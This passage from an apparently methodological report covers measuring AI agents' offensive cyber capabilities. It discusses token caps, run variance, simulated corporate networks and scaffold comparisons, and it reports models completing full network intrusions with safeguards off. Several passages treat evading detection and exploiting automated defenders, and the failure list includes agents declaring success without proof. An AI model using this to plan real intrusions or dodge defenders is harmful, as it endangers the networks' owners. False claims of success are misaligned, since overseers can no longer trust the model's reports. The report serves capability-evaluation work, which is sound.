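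If the agent can restart a single task from scratch at the cap, tokens per success is the average total it will use before it first succeeds. Restarting at the cap with the lowest tokens per success therefore uses the fewest tokens on average. In this example, restarting every 8 million tokens takes an average of 17.8 million tokens, compared with 58.6 million when restarting every 50 million.

The cap that requires the fewest tokens per success can hide much of what a model can do. This casts doubt on AISI's suggestion that stopping there can get the most out of a capability test without using too many tokens. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with a cap of 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with a cap of 50 million. A success takes at most 40 million tokens on average with the smaller cap, and at least 117 million with the larger one if failed attempts use their whole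 budget. A tester who chose the smaller cap would report a 5% success rate instead of 30%.

The low point is a good cap for estimating what an attack would cost. Estimating the most a model can do calls for a higher cap, and the tester can use the curve to see how many more tokens each further success takes. In the table, raising the cap from 8 to 20 million tokens adds one success and uses 72 million more tokens. METR also describes the option of fixing a target score and reporting the smallest budget that reaches it. This gives no finite answer if the model never reaches the target.

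Making 30 attempts at each CyberGym task cost Anthropic about $45 per task and solved two-thirds of the tasks, or about $67 per task solved. A single attempt cost at most $2 per task, or $7 per task solved. Stopping after the first success would reduce the cost of repeated attempts, but the tasks that need many attempts would still account for most of it. A curve that combines easy and hard tasks mostly shows the cost of the easy ones, so testers should draw a separate curve for each difficulty level.

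### How much identical runs vary

The CyberGym results roughly indicate how often agents succeed on one run and fail on another under the same conditions. Sonnet 4.5 scored 38 points higher with 30 attempts than with one, so its results must have varied between attempts on a large share of the tasks, even allowing for the different spending limits.

The effect on a suite's average is smaller, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. If task i has success probability p_i and the agent makes m attempts at each of N tasks, the standard deviation of the average score across identical reruns is

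√(Σ p_i(1 − p_i) / m) / N

For AISI's 71 CTF tasks, the standard error from run-to-run variation is at most about 5.9 percentage points with one attempt per task and 2.7 with five. It reaches those values only if every task has a 50% chance of being solved on each attempt. If the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others, reruns give the same score. Further attempts are therefore most likely to help on tasks where results vary between runs.

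That formula accounts for random variation between runs but not for the choice of tasks. The AI Security Institute accounts for both in its time horizons by resampling. It draws a random set of tasks from the suite, then a random set of runs for each task, and recalculates the horizon. It repeats this 1,000 times and uses the middle 95% of the results as the uncertainty range.

An estimate of tokens per success is much less stable than an average over a suite, because it is often based on only a few successes. In the example above, four of ten attempts succeeded within 8 million tokens. The 95% confidence interval for that success rate runs from 12% to 74%, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 10 million to 58 million tokens per success. Ten attempts are enough to show that a cap of 2 million tokens is too low for this task, but not to choose between 6 million and 8 million. AISI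 likewise warns that its samples are too small to estimate true success rates precisely and that its curves could shift with more data.

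## Testing multi-step intrusion in simulated networks

A CTF task contains little besides the weakness, which narrows the agent's search. In a cyber range, the agent starts with a goal and an unfamiliar network. It has to find out which machines exist, decide which ones matter and move between them. Information from one machine may only become useful on another many hours later, and a wrong assumption early on can waste all the work that follows.

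At the rate estimated in the previous section, a 100-million-token attempt would go through about 17 summaries, and any of them could drop an important detail. An agent could therefore have every skill an intrusion requires and still fail because a summary left out a fact it needed.

The network also changes during a run, because the agent leaves files and altered settings behind. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, describes a model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made on the same target. Testers who don't restore every machine between runs may credit one model with another's work.

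### Counting steps and counting completed intrusions

In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, the agent must extract data from a protected internal database. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the network has about 20 machines in four separate sections, and the agent starts without login credentials. The intrusion would take a human expert about 20 hours, and AISI divides it into 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. McFadyen and colleagues note that the agent was told when it had completed the whole task but not when it had made partial progress, so the steps were used only for scoring.

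Testers can report the average number of steps completed or the share of runs that reach the end. If an agent has the same chance q of passing each step and stops at its first failure, it finishes all 32 steps of the range with probability q^32 and completes q(1 − q^32)/(1 − q) steps on average.

| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed | Runs that finish |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 8.7 of 32 | 3% |
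| 95% | 15.3 of 32 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 of 32 | 52% |

Raising the per-step success rate from 95% to 98% increases the average number of steps completed by about half and nearly triples the share of completed runs. A tester who counts only completed runs will see almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump, while the average step count rises more steadily.

Real steps aren't equally hard, so the two scores can also rank agents differently. An agent that always stops after step 16 averages 16 steps, and so does one that finishes half its runs and completes no steps in the other half, but only the second ever reaches the database.

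AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten. The three finished runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview's unfinished runs went only slightly further than a typical Opus run. This comparison is a little unfair to Mythos Preview because it excludes only that model's best runs, but it shows that much of the six-step lead came from a few complete successes.

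Step counts assume a particular route, so an agent that finds an unexpected way to the goal may skip steps and score less than it deserves. But they do help show where an agent failed. AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but AISI found that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-IT part of the network, so the failure was poor evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

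### Budgets and plateaus on The Last Ones

AISI's April results for The Last Ones include attempts with up to 100 million tokens, but not every model had the same number of long runs:

| Model | Runs averaged up to 10 million tokens | Runs averaged from 10 to 100 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 5 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 15 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 5 |
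| GPT-5.3 Codex | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 10 | 10 |

For four of these models, the progress curve is based on all runs up to 10 million tokens, but only on the five long runs beyond that. If those five happened to go better or worse than the rest, the curve will jump or dip at 10 million tokens for reasons unrelated to the token budget. The two oldest models have no results above 10 million tokens, so AISI can compare them with newer models only at the lower budget.

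McFadyen and colleagues analysed five of the models with a 100-million-token cap. Three were still improving at the cap. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off at a low score, while Mythos Preview, the newest, had levelled off at a high score.

The 1-point plateau threshold, which the researchers also used for CTF tasks, is very strict here. One extra step in one of five runs adds 0.625 percentage points to the average. If that step came between 50 and 100 million tokens, growth would be about 2.1 points per tenfold increase in tokens, twice the threshold. With ten runs, growth would still be just above 1 point. A model therefore counts as levelled off only if none of its runs gained a step in the second half of the budget.

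Sonnet 4.5's five runs therefore used up to 250 million tokens in total without progress. The model had probably reached the limit of its ability with this scaffold, but it's less clear whether it was unable to do just one step or several. A step the model can't do blocks all the later ones, even if it could do most of those. A tester could find out by starting new runs from a copy of the network saved just past the blocked step.

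Mythos Preview's plateau has a different cause, at least in part. Runs that reach the database have no steps left to complete, so the average flattens as more runs finish. This range can't measure what the model could do beyond that point, and a harder network might show that extra tokens still help it.

In its April post, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, which seems to contradict this plateau. The results probably differ because AISI first tested an earlier checkpoint (a version of the model saved at a particular point in its development), whereas McFadyen and colleagues used a newer and stronger one.

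### Zero Energy

AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models. Its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted way in, so nobody could be sure in advance that an agent would find one.

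AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for some time. Two models solved it on their first attempt. The times and costs below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
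| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. The five-hour figure in Constantin's headline comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took almost three times as long.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on this network, so its success rate is at least 78% with 95% confidence. The same lower bound for GPT-6 Astra is 76%, which is too close to distinguish the two models. GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper, however, because it finished sooner. Its median cost divided by its median time was roughly $11 an hour, compared with $10 for GPT-6 Astra.

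However, all of these runs were on one network. Twelve runs are good evidence that the model can repeat its success on Zero Energy, but they are weak evidence about other companies' networks if every run relied on the same mistake by the builders. McFadyen and colleagues similarly left The Last Ones out of their analysis of reach and reliability because a range is only a single task.

Long runs are also hard to schedule. According to the AISI talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, the institute chose automated tests early on because it often gets only a short period with a model before its release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, for example. In four days, a model as slow as GPT-6 Astra could complete only about two typical runs one after the other, so the tester needs several identical copies of the network to run tests in parallel.

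AISI noted that the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this in its ranges before. The range may partly explain the change, because an agent has less reason to do original research when known techniques can exploit a weakness planted in the network. Running the Astra models on The Last Ones and reading their trajectories would help show whether they work this way when they don't have to.

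### What the missing defenders leave out

The Zero Energy tests measured what the models can do with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off. The AI Security Institute points out that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use, where the safeguards are on.

A configuration error also gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They still had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively started with an attacker's foothold in the network. AISI concludes that the results support OpenAI's decision to give the models its highest cyber-risk rating. One criterion for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target, but the runs are strong evidence about moving through a network from a foothold and weaker evidence about getting in from outside. Thesis9 reports that the next version will test the two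 starting points separately.

Zero Energy is also smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, and the agents had no internet access. A small network gives an agent fewer ways in but less to search, so it's hard to say whether the network's size made the task easier.

The largest omission is a security team. Zero Energy has automated security controls, but nobody was watching for intruders and responding to them. The Last Ones has no active defenders either. On both ranges, the agent loses little more than time and tokens when a command fails.

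On a defended network, every command also risks discovery. If each command had a 0.1% chance of provoking a response that ends the intrusion, the agent would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 commands and a 0.7% chance of lasting 5,000. Past some point, a larger budget would help little, even if it sharply raises the success rate on an undefended range. An agent that plans carefully and issues fewer commands would have an advantage that current ranges barely measure.

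Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that skill at avoiding detection doesn't automatically improve with other offensive skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on short tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on evasion tasks it scored 52%, compared with 51%. Much of the improvement between these models was in skills that help a model succeed in simulated networks that are undefended.

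Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra never succeeded against fully hardened targets, although it solved Zero Energy every time. The results are consistent because the targets were different, but they show that "hardened" has no fixed meaning. A published claim about a hardened network should state which defences were running and whether anyone was responding to alerts.

RAND recommends that testers include active defenders, and AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Human defenders will make results harder to compare, because their performance varies from day to day. An automated defender would be more consistent, but an agent might succeed by exploiting patterns specific to that defender.

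### More compute or a better model?

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne et al., 2026) compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 to 9.8 over that period. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. A 59% gain on 9.8 steps would give about 15.6, close to the 16 that Opus 4.6 averaged in AISI's April results.

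A tenfold increase in the token budget added up to about six steps for a strong model, and 18 months of model development added about eight. But an older model can't make up the difference by using more tokens. Even if the weakest model gained 59% from every tenfold increase, it would need nearly four such increases, or about 60 billion tokens, to reach 9.8 steps. Sonnet 4.5's plateau suggests that the weakest model would stop improving long before then.

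Further training can change a model's results even when its name and the token budget stay the same. With up to 100 million tokens, the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier one. That difference alone could easily be luck (two-sided p = 0.37 on Fisher's test). GPT-5.5's published score also changed, from two of ten in The Decoder's report to three of ten in a later post by the AI Security Institute. However, the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, so its improvement is probably real. Testers should record the checkpoint as well as the model's name.

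Budgets are harder to compare on Zero Energy because Thesis9 reports its runs in hours and dollars, not tokens. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 for earlier attempts at The Last Ones. The same limit on Zero Energy would have stopped at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs, since their median cost was $168. A 24-hour limit would have stopped at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs.

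This makes it important to know how long GPT-5.6 Sol had before it failed. AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. In July 2026 it had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The Last Ones has a planted route, and a high score there evidently didn't predict success on a range that lacks one.

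A larger budget may not have been enough. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model had clear limitations against hardened targets and performed worse when a task required sustained logical coherence over a long period. Extra tokens make a run longer, and the model was already weak on long tasks. Irregular used different tasks, though, so its findings only make this explanation plausible.

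Even if the budget doesn't explain the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the gap can't be attributed to model generation alone, because Sol is OpenAI's cheaper line and Astra its more expensive one. Comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra keeps the tier the same, but both solved the range every time, so the comparison can only show a gain in speed and cost. AISI could test the budget explanation directly by letting GPT-5.6 Sol run for longer than GPT-6 Astra's slowest successful run and checking whether Sol was still finding new information about the network when it stopped.

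## Deciding whether a reasoning model needs a specialised scaffold

AISI said that different prompts, as well as more time, might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy. Prompts are part of the scaffold. The simplest scaffold is a loop with a shell, a short prompt and compaction. A specialised scaffold adds parts designed for security work, and each part is worth adding only if the model doesn't already do that job well by itself.

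| Function | What a specialised scaffold adds | What a plain loop relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A written list or tree of tasks, updated after each result | The model's own reasoning |
| Division of labour | Separate agents for reading code, running attacks and so on | One agent |
| Memory | A store of findings, sometimes kept from earlier tasks | The trajectory, compacted when it gets long |
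| Tool interfaces | Purpose-built tools with fixed input formats | A shell |
| Task context | Attack guides, databases of weaknesses, facts about the test | The task description |
| Verification | A second agent or a program that checks commands and findings | The model's own checks |

### Scaffolds built for weaker models

Early scaffolds mostly compensated for models' weaknesses. Models in 2023 tended to lose track of long conversations, so PentestGPT had the model maintain a task tree, an outline of the whole intrusion. *STRIATUM-CTF* (Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues, 2026) describes the tree as a way of breaking an objective into smaller parts.

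Some security programs, such as debuggers, stay open and wait for more input, which is awkward for an agent that sends one command at a time. EnIGMA, a 2024 scaffold, gave the model special tools for these programs and solved 72 of the 100 high-school-level puzzles in InterCode-CTF.

A few months later, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research got a higher score without interactive tools (*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, 2024). They used GPT-4o in a loop that alternated between a thought and a command. Their best version solved 81 of 85 tasks (95%). The comparison favours the plain agent, because it had five attempts at each task and the researchers had excluded 15 tasks, mostly ones that needed unavailable internet resources. If all 72 tasks that EnIGMA solved were among the remaining 85, its score on them would be 85%.

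The plain agent also had some help from OpenAI's o1-preview, which wrote a plan partway through each attempt for GPT-4o to follow. Without any plan, the agent solved 78 tasks instead of 81, and with a plan from GPT-4o it solved 79. Removing the feature that forced GPT-4o to write its commands in a valid format reduced the total from 81 to 73. Valid commands seem to have mattered more to this agent than a plan, though differences of two or three tasks could be due to chance.

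### The case for a plain loop

Several comparisons from 2026 suggest that general coding agents now do as well as most scaffolds designed for hacking. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open-source penetration-testing frameworks on the same web challenges, using the same DeepSeek model throughout. It also tested two general coding agents, Moonshot's Kimi CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, with a minimal prompt. Kimi CLI scored 72 and Claude Code 69, ahead of most specialised frameworks.

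But one specialised framework, LuaN1aoAgent, scored 83, so a good design could still beat a plain loop. The main comparison also used DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2 rather than the Reasoner version. It therefore shows that many specialised scaffolds add little even to a model that isn't reasoning at length. This is more a criticism of those scaffolds than evidence that reasoning has replaced them.

In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one model in five scaffolds on 33 Cybench tasks. Most of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, which developed one of the scaffolds, a security framework called CAI.

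| Scaffold | Tasks solved | Input tokens | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code (general coding) | 15 | 1,010 million | $5,122 |
| Codex (general coding) | 15 | 339 million | $1,713 |
| Mistral Vibe (general coding) | 10 | 193 million | $970 |
| GCAI (small security scaffold) | 10 | 294 million | $1,279 |
| CAI (security framework) | 7 | 159 million | $727 |

Codex, the general agent, solved nine tasks that CAI didn't, and CAI solved one that Codex didn't (p = 0.02 on McNemar's test). Codex was clearly better in this set-up, but it also cost more than twice as much overall. CAI's cost per solved task was slightly lower, at $104 compared with $114 for Codex. Because CAI stops at $10 or 100 turns per run, it's unclear how many tasks it would have solved with Codex's budget. A scaffold can also waste tokens, since Claude Code used three times as many as Codex to solve the same number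 of tasks.

The researchers chose a model of middling ability because they expected a frontier model to solve the easier tasks in any scaffold, which would hide the differences between scaffolds. That choice makes sense for comparing scaffolds, but the differences may be smaller on the best current models.

According to *SWE-Test*, Anthropic's security researchers also report that current models can find serious, previously unknown flaws in well-tested, real-world software without any specialised scaffold. This doesn't show how many more flaws the models would find with a better scaffold.

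### The case for more structure

Co-RedTeam, a system from Google researchers, is a good example of the opposite approach. It has separate agents to plan, check, run and evaluate each step of an attack, along with tools for browsing code, documents on common weaknesses and a memory of earlier tasks. He, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RedTeam*, removed one component at a time, using Gemini 2.5 Pro:

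| Version | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full system | 59.1% | 31.5% |
| Without the agent that checks commands | 52.3% | 28.3% |
| Without documents on weaknesses | 55.2% | 30.2% |
| Without code-browsing tools | 47.5% | 27.9% |
| Without long-term memory | 50.0% | 22.6% |
| Without running commands | 17.5% | 14.3% |

Removing the ability to run commands caused by far the largest loss, but any plain loop with a shell has that ability. The other rows are the relevant ones for deciding whether to specialise, and they show losses of 4 to 12 points on Cybench and 1 to 9 on CyberGym. On the full 40-task Cybench, 4 points would be fewer than two tasks.

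Co-RedTeam's lead over general agents should shrink as models improve if better models make this structure unnecessary. On Cybench, its lead over the best alternative fell from 27 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16 with the newer Gemini 3 Pro. But the lead rose from 15 points to 16 on CyberGym and stayed at 17.5 on BountyBench's exploitation tasks. These results are the best evidence that specialised scaffolds remain useful, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

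The main uncertainty is how much compute each system used. He et al. report that Co-RedTeam took about as long per task as the alternatives (362 seconds on Cybench, against 387 to 392 with Gemini 2.5 Pro), but running time is only a rough guide to token use.

*SWE-Test* compares scaffolds on a different kind of task. The agent must produce an input that makes a real program take a particular branch (one of the alternative paths at a decision point in the code). These are pass rates when the agent could check how close each input came:

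| Model | Claude Code | Developer's own scaffold | Terminus 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | – | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | – | 20.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 16.7% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | – | 1.7% |

All five models did better in Claude Code than in Terminus 2, another general-purpose scaffold. Kimi-K2.6 also succeeded far less often in Terminus 2 than in Kimi Code, its developer's scaffold, even though it made more tool calls in Terminus 2 (a median of 242.5 per recorded attempt, compared with 68).

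Some of these pass rates rest on few attempts, because each configuration had one attempt at each of 60 tasks and the rates exclude attempts that produced no score. Kimi-K2.6 had only one success in Terminus 2, so its 3.7% pass rate implies about 27 valid attempts. If the missing attempts were mostly crashes or timeouts, the problem may be reliability more than reasoning. Even so, the overall pattern is too consistent to dismiss.

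However, none of these scaffolds was designed for security. The results are strong evidence that models need a good scaffold, but they provide little evidence about whether it must be a specialised one. "Plain" scaffolds clearly differ a lot, and a tester who picks a poor one will underestimate the model.

The security company depthfirst makes the broadest claim for specialisation, and it sells a security agent. depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* describes raising the score on a development set of 50 CyberGym tasks in stages:

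| Change | Approximate success rate |
|---|---:|
| Basic agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% |
| Same agent with GPT-5 | 30% |
| Prompt explains how the test runs each input | 38% |
| Agent can edit and recompile the program | 41% |
| Separate agent adds debugging output first | 48% |
| Main agent can delegate small jobs | 51% |

The prompt change took almost no effort. It told agents that the right input would definitely cause a crash, so they kept looking for one. Without it, they would submit a plausible input, see no crash, conclude that the test was broken and give up. The ability to recompile the program helped only a little at first because the agent rarely used it, and it helped more once a separate agent had that job.

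The final depthfirst system scored about 53% on roughly 1,320 tasks outside the development set. The company calls this a 90% improvement on the earlier best of about 28%, but that result used Claude Sonnet 4.5, while depthfirst used GPT-5. With GPT-5 throughout, the score on the development set rose from 30% to 51%. Each task in that set is worth two percentage points, so the smaller gains along the way could easily be luck. The company's account includes no token counts, and no independent replication appears to be public.

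Soon afterwards, Anthropic reported 50% for Claude Opus 4.5. depthfirst argues that better models and better scaffolds add to each other, but it didn't test its system with Opus 4.5. If the newer model already persisted after failed inputs and added its own debugging output, much of the scaffold's benefit would disappear. MiMo-V2.6's later score of 94.0% leaves little room for any scaffold to help on this task, even allowing for Xiaomi's corrections to the benchmark. depthfirst later argued in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that this version of CyberGym should no longer be the main measure of cyber capability.

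### A fair test with equal budgets

A fair test compares the scaffold with a plain loop that has the same model, reasoning effort, installed programs and facts about the task, so that only the structure differs. For example, depthfirst's explanation of how the test works would fit in a plain agent's prompt, so a tester should include it in both set-ups before judging whether the extra agents help.

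The total token budget must also match, counting everything that planners, reviewers and summarisers use. In an invented example with 40 tasks, a plain agent always solves 10, has a 50% chance of solving each of another 12, and never solves the remaining 18. Each attempt uses 5 million tokens. A specialised scaffold has three agents that use 5 million each.

| Set-up | Tokens per task | Expected tasks solved |
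|---|---:|---:|
| Plain agent, one attempt | 5 million | 16 |
| Specialised scaffold | 15 million | 20 |
| Plain agent, three attempts | 15 million | 20.5 |

The third row shows that the scaffold did no better than three plain attempts, which solve 10 + 12 × (1 − 0.5³) = 20.5 tasks on average. Without that row, the scaffold would appear to have raised the success rate from 40% to 50%. A tester should also try one plain attempt with all 15 million tokens, since a scaffold that does better than repeated attempts may still do worse than a single longer attempt.

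Each set-up also needs several runs. If both vary as much between runs as the plain agent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 6 percentage points with one run each and about 2.7 with five. A 10-point gap between single runs could therefore easily be luck.

*Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) describes a real experiment very close to this example. It compared one agent with four multi-agent designs on 20 small vulnerable programs, using three models and running each design 120 times. Software checked whether each reported flaw was real. The cost per run below is calculated from the paper's cost per confirmed finding.

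| Design | Confirmed findings | Average cost per run |
|---|---:|---:|
| One agent | 61 of 120 | 2.9 cents |
| Three independent agents, keeping the best result | 77 of 120 | 9.2 cents |
| Three agents that vote on the likeliest flaw | 55 of 120 | 9.7 cents |
| A planner that sends one suspected flaw to a specialist | 44 of 120 | 4.2 cents |
| Two branches and a final checker | 62 of 120 | 8.0 cents |

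The most successful design cost about three times as much per run as the single agent. Its three agents didn't communicate, so each run was just three separate attempts at the same task. The three designs whose agents coordinated cost more than the single agent and found at most one more flaw. However, the programs were only 15 to 44 lines long, so there was hardly any work to divide. Splitting the work might help more in a codebase too large for one agent to read.

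Removing components one at a time, as He and colleagues did, has a similar problem. Without its checking agent, Co-RedTeam loses the checks but probably also uses fewer tokens. A fairer comparison would give those tokens to the remaining agents, for example as extra rounds. This might not change the results much, because Co-RedTeam stopped improving on Cybench before the 20-round limit, after about 13 rounds with Gemini 3 Pro and 17 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

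### Which functions are still worth adding

**Planning** is probably the easiest function to leave to a reasoning model. Palisade's separate plan led to only three more solved tasks in 2024, even though GPT-4o was handling most of the steps. Weaker planners may still benefit from a written routine. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of agents that investigate break-ins for defenders, gave its agents general instructions from experienced investigators. Models that had planned poorly without the instructions improved the most. A task tree is worth adding only if trajectories show the model losing track of its plan.

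The evidence for **division of labour** between agents is weak. The best argument for it is that a helper agent can read a lot of code and return a short answer, which saves space in the main agent's context window. Peng and colleagues found that single agents used more tokens per call than most multi-agent frameworks on hard tasks. But three of the six best frameworks on the easy and medium tasks were single-agent designs.

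Sharing findings between agents has so far shown little clear benefit. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran four scaffolds in parallel on each task and solved 17 tasks. When they added a shared file for notes, the total rose to 19. They list five newly solved tasks, but three of those were solved by the CAI scaffold, which never read or wrote a note, so most of the gain was probably luck.

**Memory** within one attempt now depends mostly on compaction, which general coding agents already have. Better reasoning doesn't give a model memory across tasks, because it normally starts each attempt knowing nothing about the previous ones. Co-RedTeam's long-term memory raised its CyberGym score by 9 points, more than any other component except the ability to run commands. Success rates kept rising during the test when the system could add to its memory, and levelled off early when it couldn't. Because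 this memory makes each attempt depend on earlier ones, the resulting score isn't comparable with that of an agent that starts afresh, so a tester should report both.

**Tool interfaces** matter a lot, but more tools aren't necessarily better. When Peng and colleagues removed many of CyberStrikeAI's tools, the framework's score stayed about the same because the agent wrote Python code to replace them. The two Astra models also built and repaired their own tools on Zero Energy. A working shell and the standard programs are probably enough to start with.

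Some developers argue for tools that reject badly formed commands before they run. Hugglestone and colleagues gave their agent such tools, but they used the same tools in every run, so they couldn't measure the benefit. They propose measuring it by comparing those tools with a raw shell that has the same programs installed.

**Task context** is worth adding when it contains facts that the model can't find out for itself, such as how the test runs an input. General advice has a much weaker record. Peng and colleagues removed the knowledge bases from six frameworks, and three improved significantly, including LuaN1aoAgent, which rose from 83 to 90. The knowledge bases often returned information about the wrong kind of target, which led the agents to look for flaws that weren't there. They helped consistently when they contained tested exploits for specific known vulnerabilities.

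Hugglestone and colleagues also varied how much written guidance Claude Sonnet 4.5 received, from 591 tokens to 36,001. Success on 15 puzzles rose from 35 of 45 runs to 39, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Nine puzzles were too easy to show any difference. On the other six, the model succeeded in 8 of 18 runs with the least guidance and 12 of 18 with the most, so a substantial benefit is still possible.

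*When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the same runs, suggests that guidance adds little when tools give fast, precise feedback, because the agent can correct itself. A possible exception is a puzzle in which the agent had to recover a PIN from tiny differences in a program's response time. With no guidance on such attacks, the agent used an unsuitable technique and failed all three times. It succeeded twice with a set of attack templates, but only once with all the guidance, which included lessons that favoured the unsuitable technique. A short guide for a specific weakness is therefore probably more useful than a large library.

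Verification outside the model is still worthwhile when a program can do it. The evidence for using a second model as the verifier is weaker. Co-RedTeam's command checker added 7 points on Cybench and 3 on CyberGym with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the comparison did not match token budgets. Its critic, which reviews suspected flaws before any attack, raised detection on BountyBench from 10.0% to 12.5%. A stronger model may catch more of its own bad commands, and rerunning the equal-budget test without the checker would show whether it does.

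## Finding out which planning failures reasoning reduces

To find out which mistakes a separate planner or checker would need to catch, an evaluator has to read trajectories and label what went wrong in each, because a success rate doesn't show why attempts failed. If the labels are reliable, comparing them at low and high reasoning effort shows which mistakes reasoning reduces.

### Five failures to look for

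| Failure | What the coder looks for |
|---|---|
| Wrong first hypothesis | The first route the agent commits to can't lead to the goal |
| Staying with a disproved hypothesis | The agent keeps trying variants of an idea after results have contradicted it |
| Forgetting earlier findings | The agent searches again for a fact it already found, or acts as if the fact were false |
| Repeating failed actions | The agent reruns a failed command although nothing relevant has changed |
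| Stopping too soon | The agent gives up with budget and untested leads remaining, or declares success without proof |

A wrong first hypothesis may still have been a reasonable bet, so the coder should note whether the agent already had evidence against it.

These failures often occur together. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) reviews three stalled runs of an older version of PentestGPT on practice machines. In one, the agent found a file whose name was the password, but it mistook the decoy text inside for the password and then spent about ten rounds guessing logins. In another, it reanalysed a recording of network traffic as though it had never seen it.

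In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) labelled 200 failed attempts by five systems. They attributed 18% to forgetting and 16% to premature commitment, which covers both picking a poor route early and staying on it. They assigned each attempt to only one category, so the figures don't show when failures occurred together, as in the password example. Annotators can capture these combinations by allowing several labels per trajectory and recording the step at which each failure first appears.

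How often agents give up depends heavily on the model. In the reverse-engineering tests by Benkraouda and colleagues, agents gave up in 25% of all failed runs, but OpenAI's Codex model gave up in 98% of its failures. GPT-5.4 gave up in 24% of its failures, compared with 2% for the older GPT-5. A prompt that told Codex to persist turned only 10% to 15% of its failures into successes, so most of the runs it abandoned would probably have failed anyway.

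### Getting coders to agree

Two people should label the same trajectories independently before they discuss them. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of decisions on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses the label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

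Suppose two coders each apply "stopped too soon" to 10 of 100 trajectories, but only five of those trajectories are the same. They agree on 90 trajectories, but would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44. Raw agreement is high mainly because the label is rare. *AlphaDiana* (2026) reports a similar gap, with 88% agreement but a kappa of 0.54 between a model judge and two human coders.

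Repetition is particularly hard to label consistently. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people labelled 536 cases from multi-agent systems and agreed least on repeated or stalled progress, with a kappa of 0.37 (using a version for three labellers). A written rule helps. For example, Lovelace and colleagues decided that changing only a username, path, word list or command option doesn't count as a new approach.

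Deng and colleagues' two coders settled their disagreements by discussion, but the paper doesn't report kappa, a measure of how well the coders agreed. The difference between 18% and 16% is therefore too small to show that forgetting is the more common problem.

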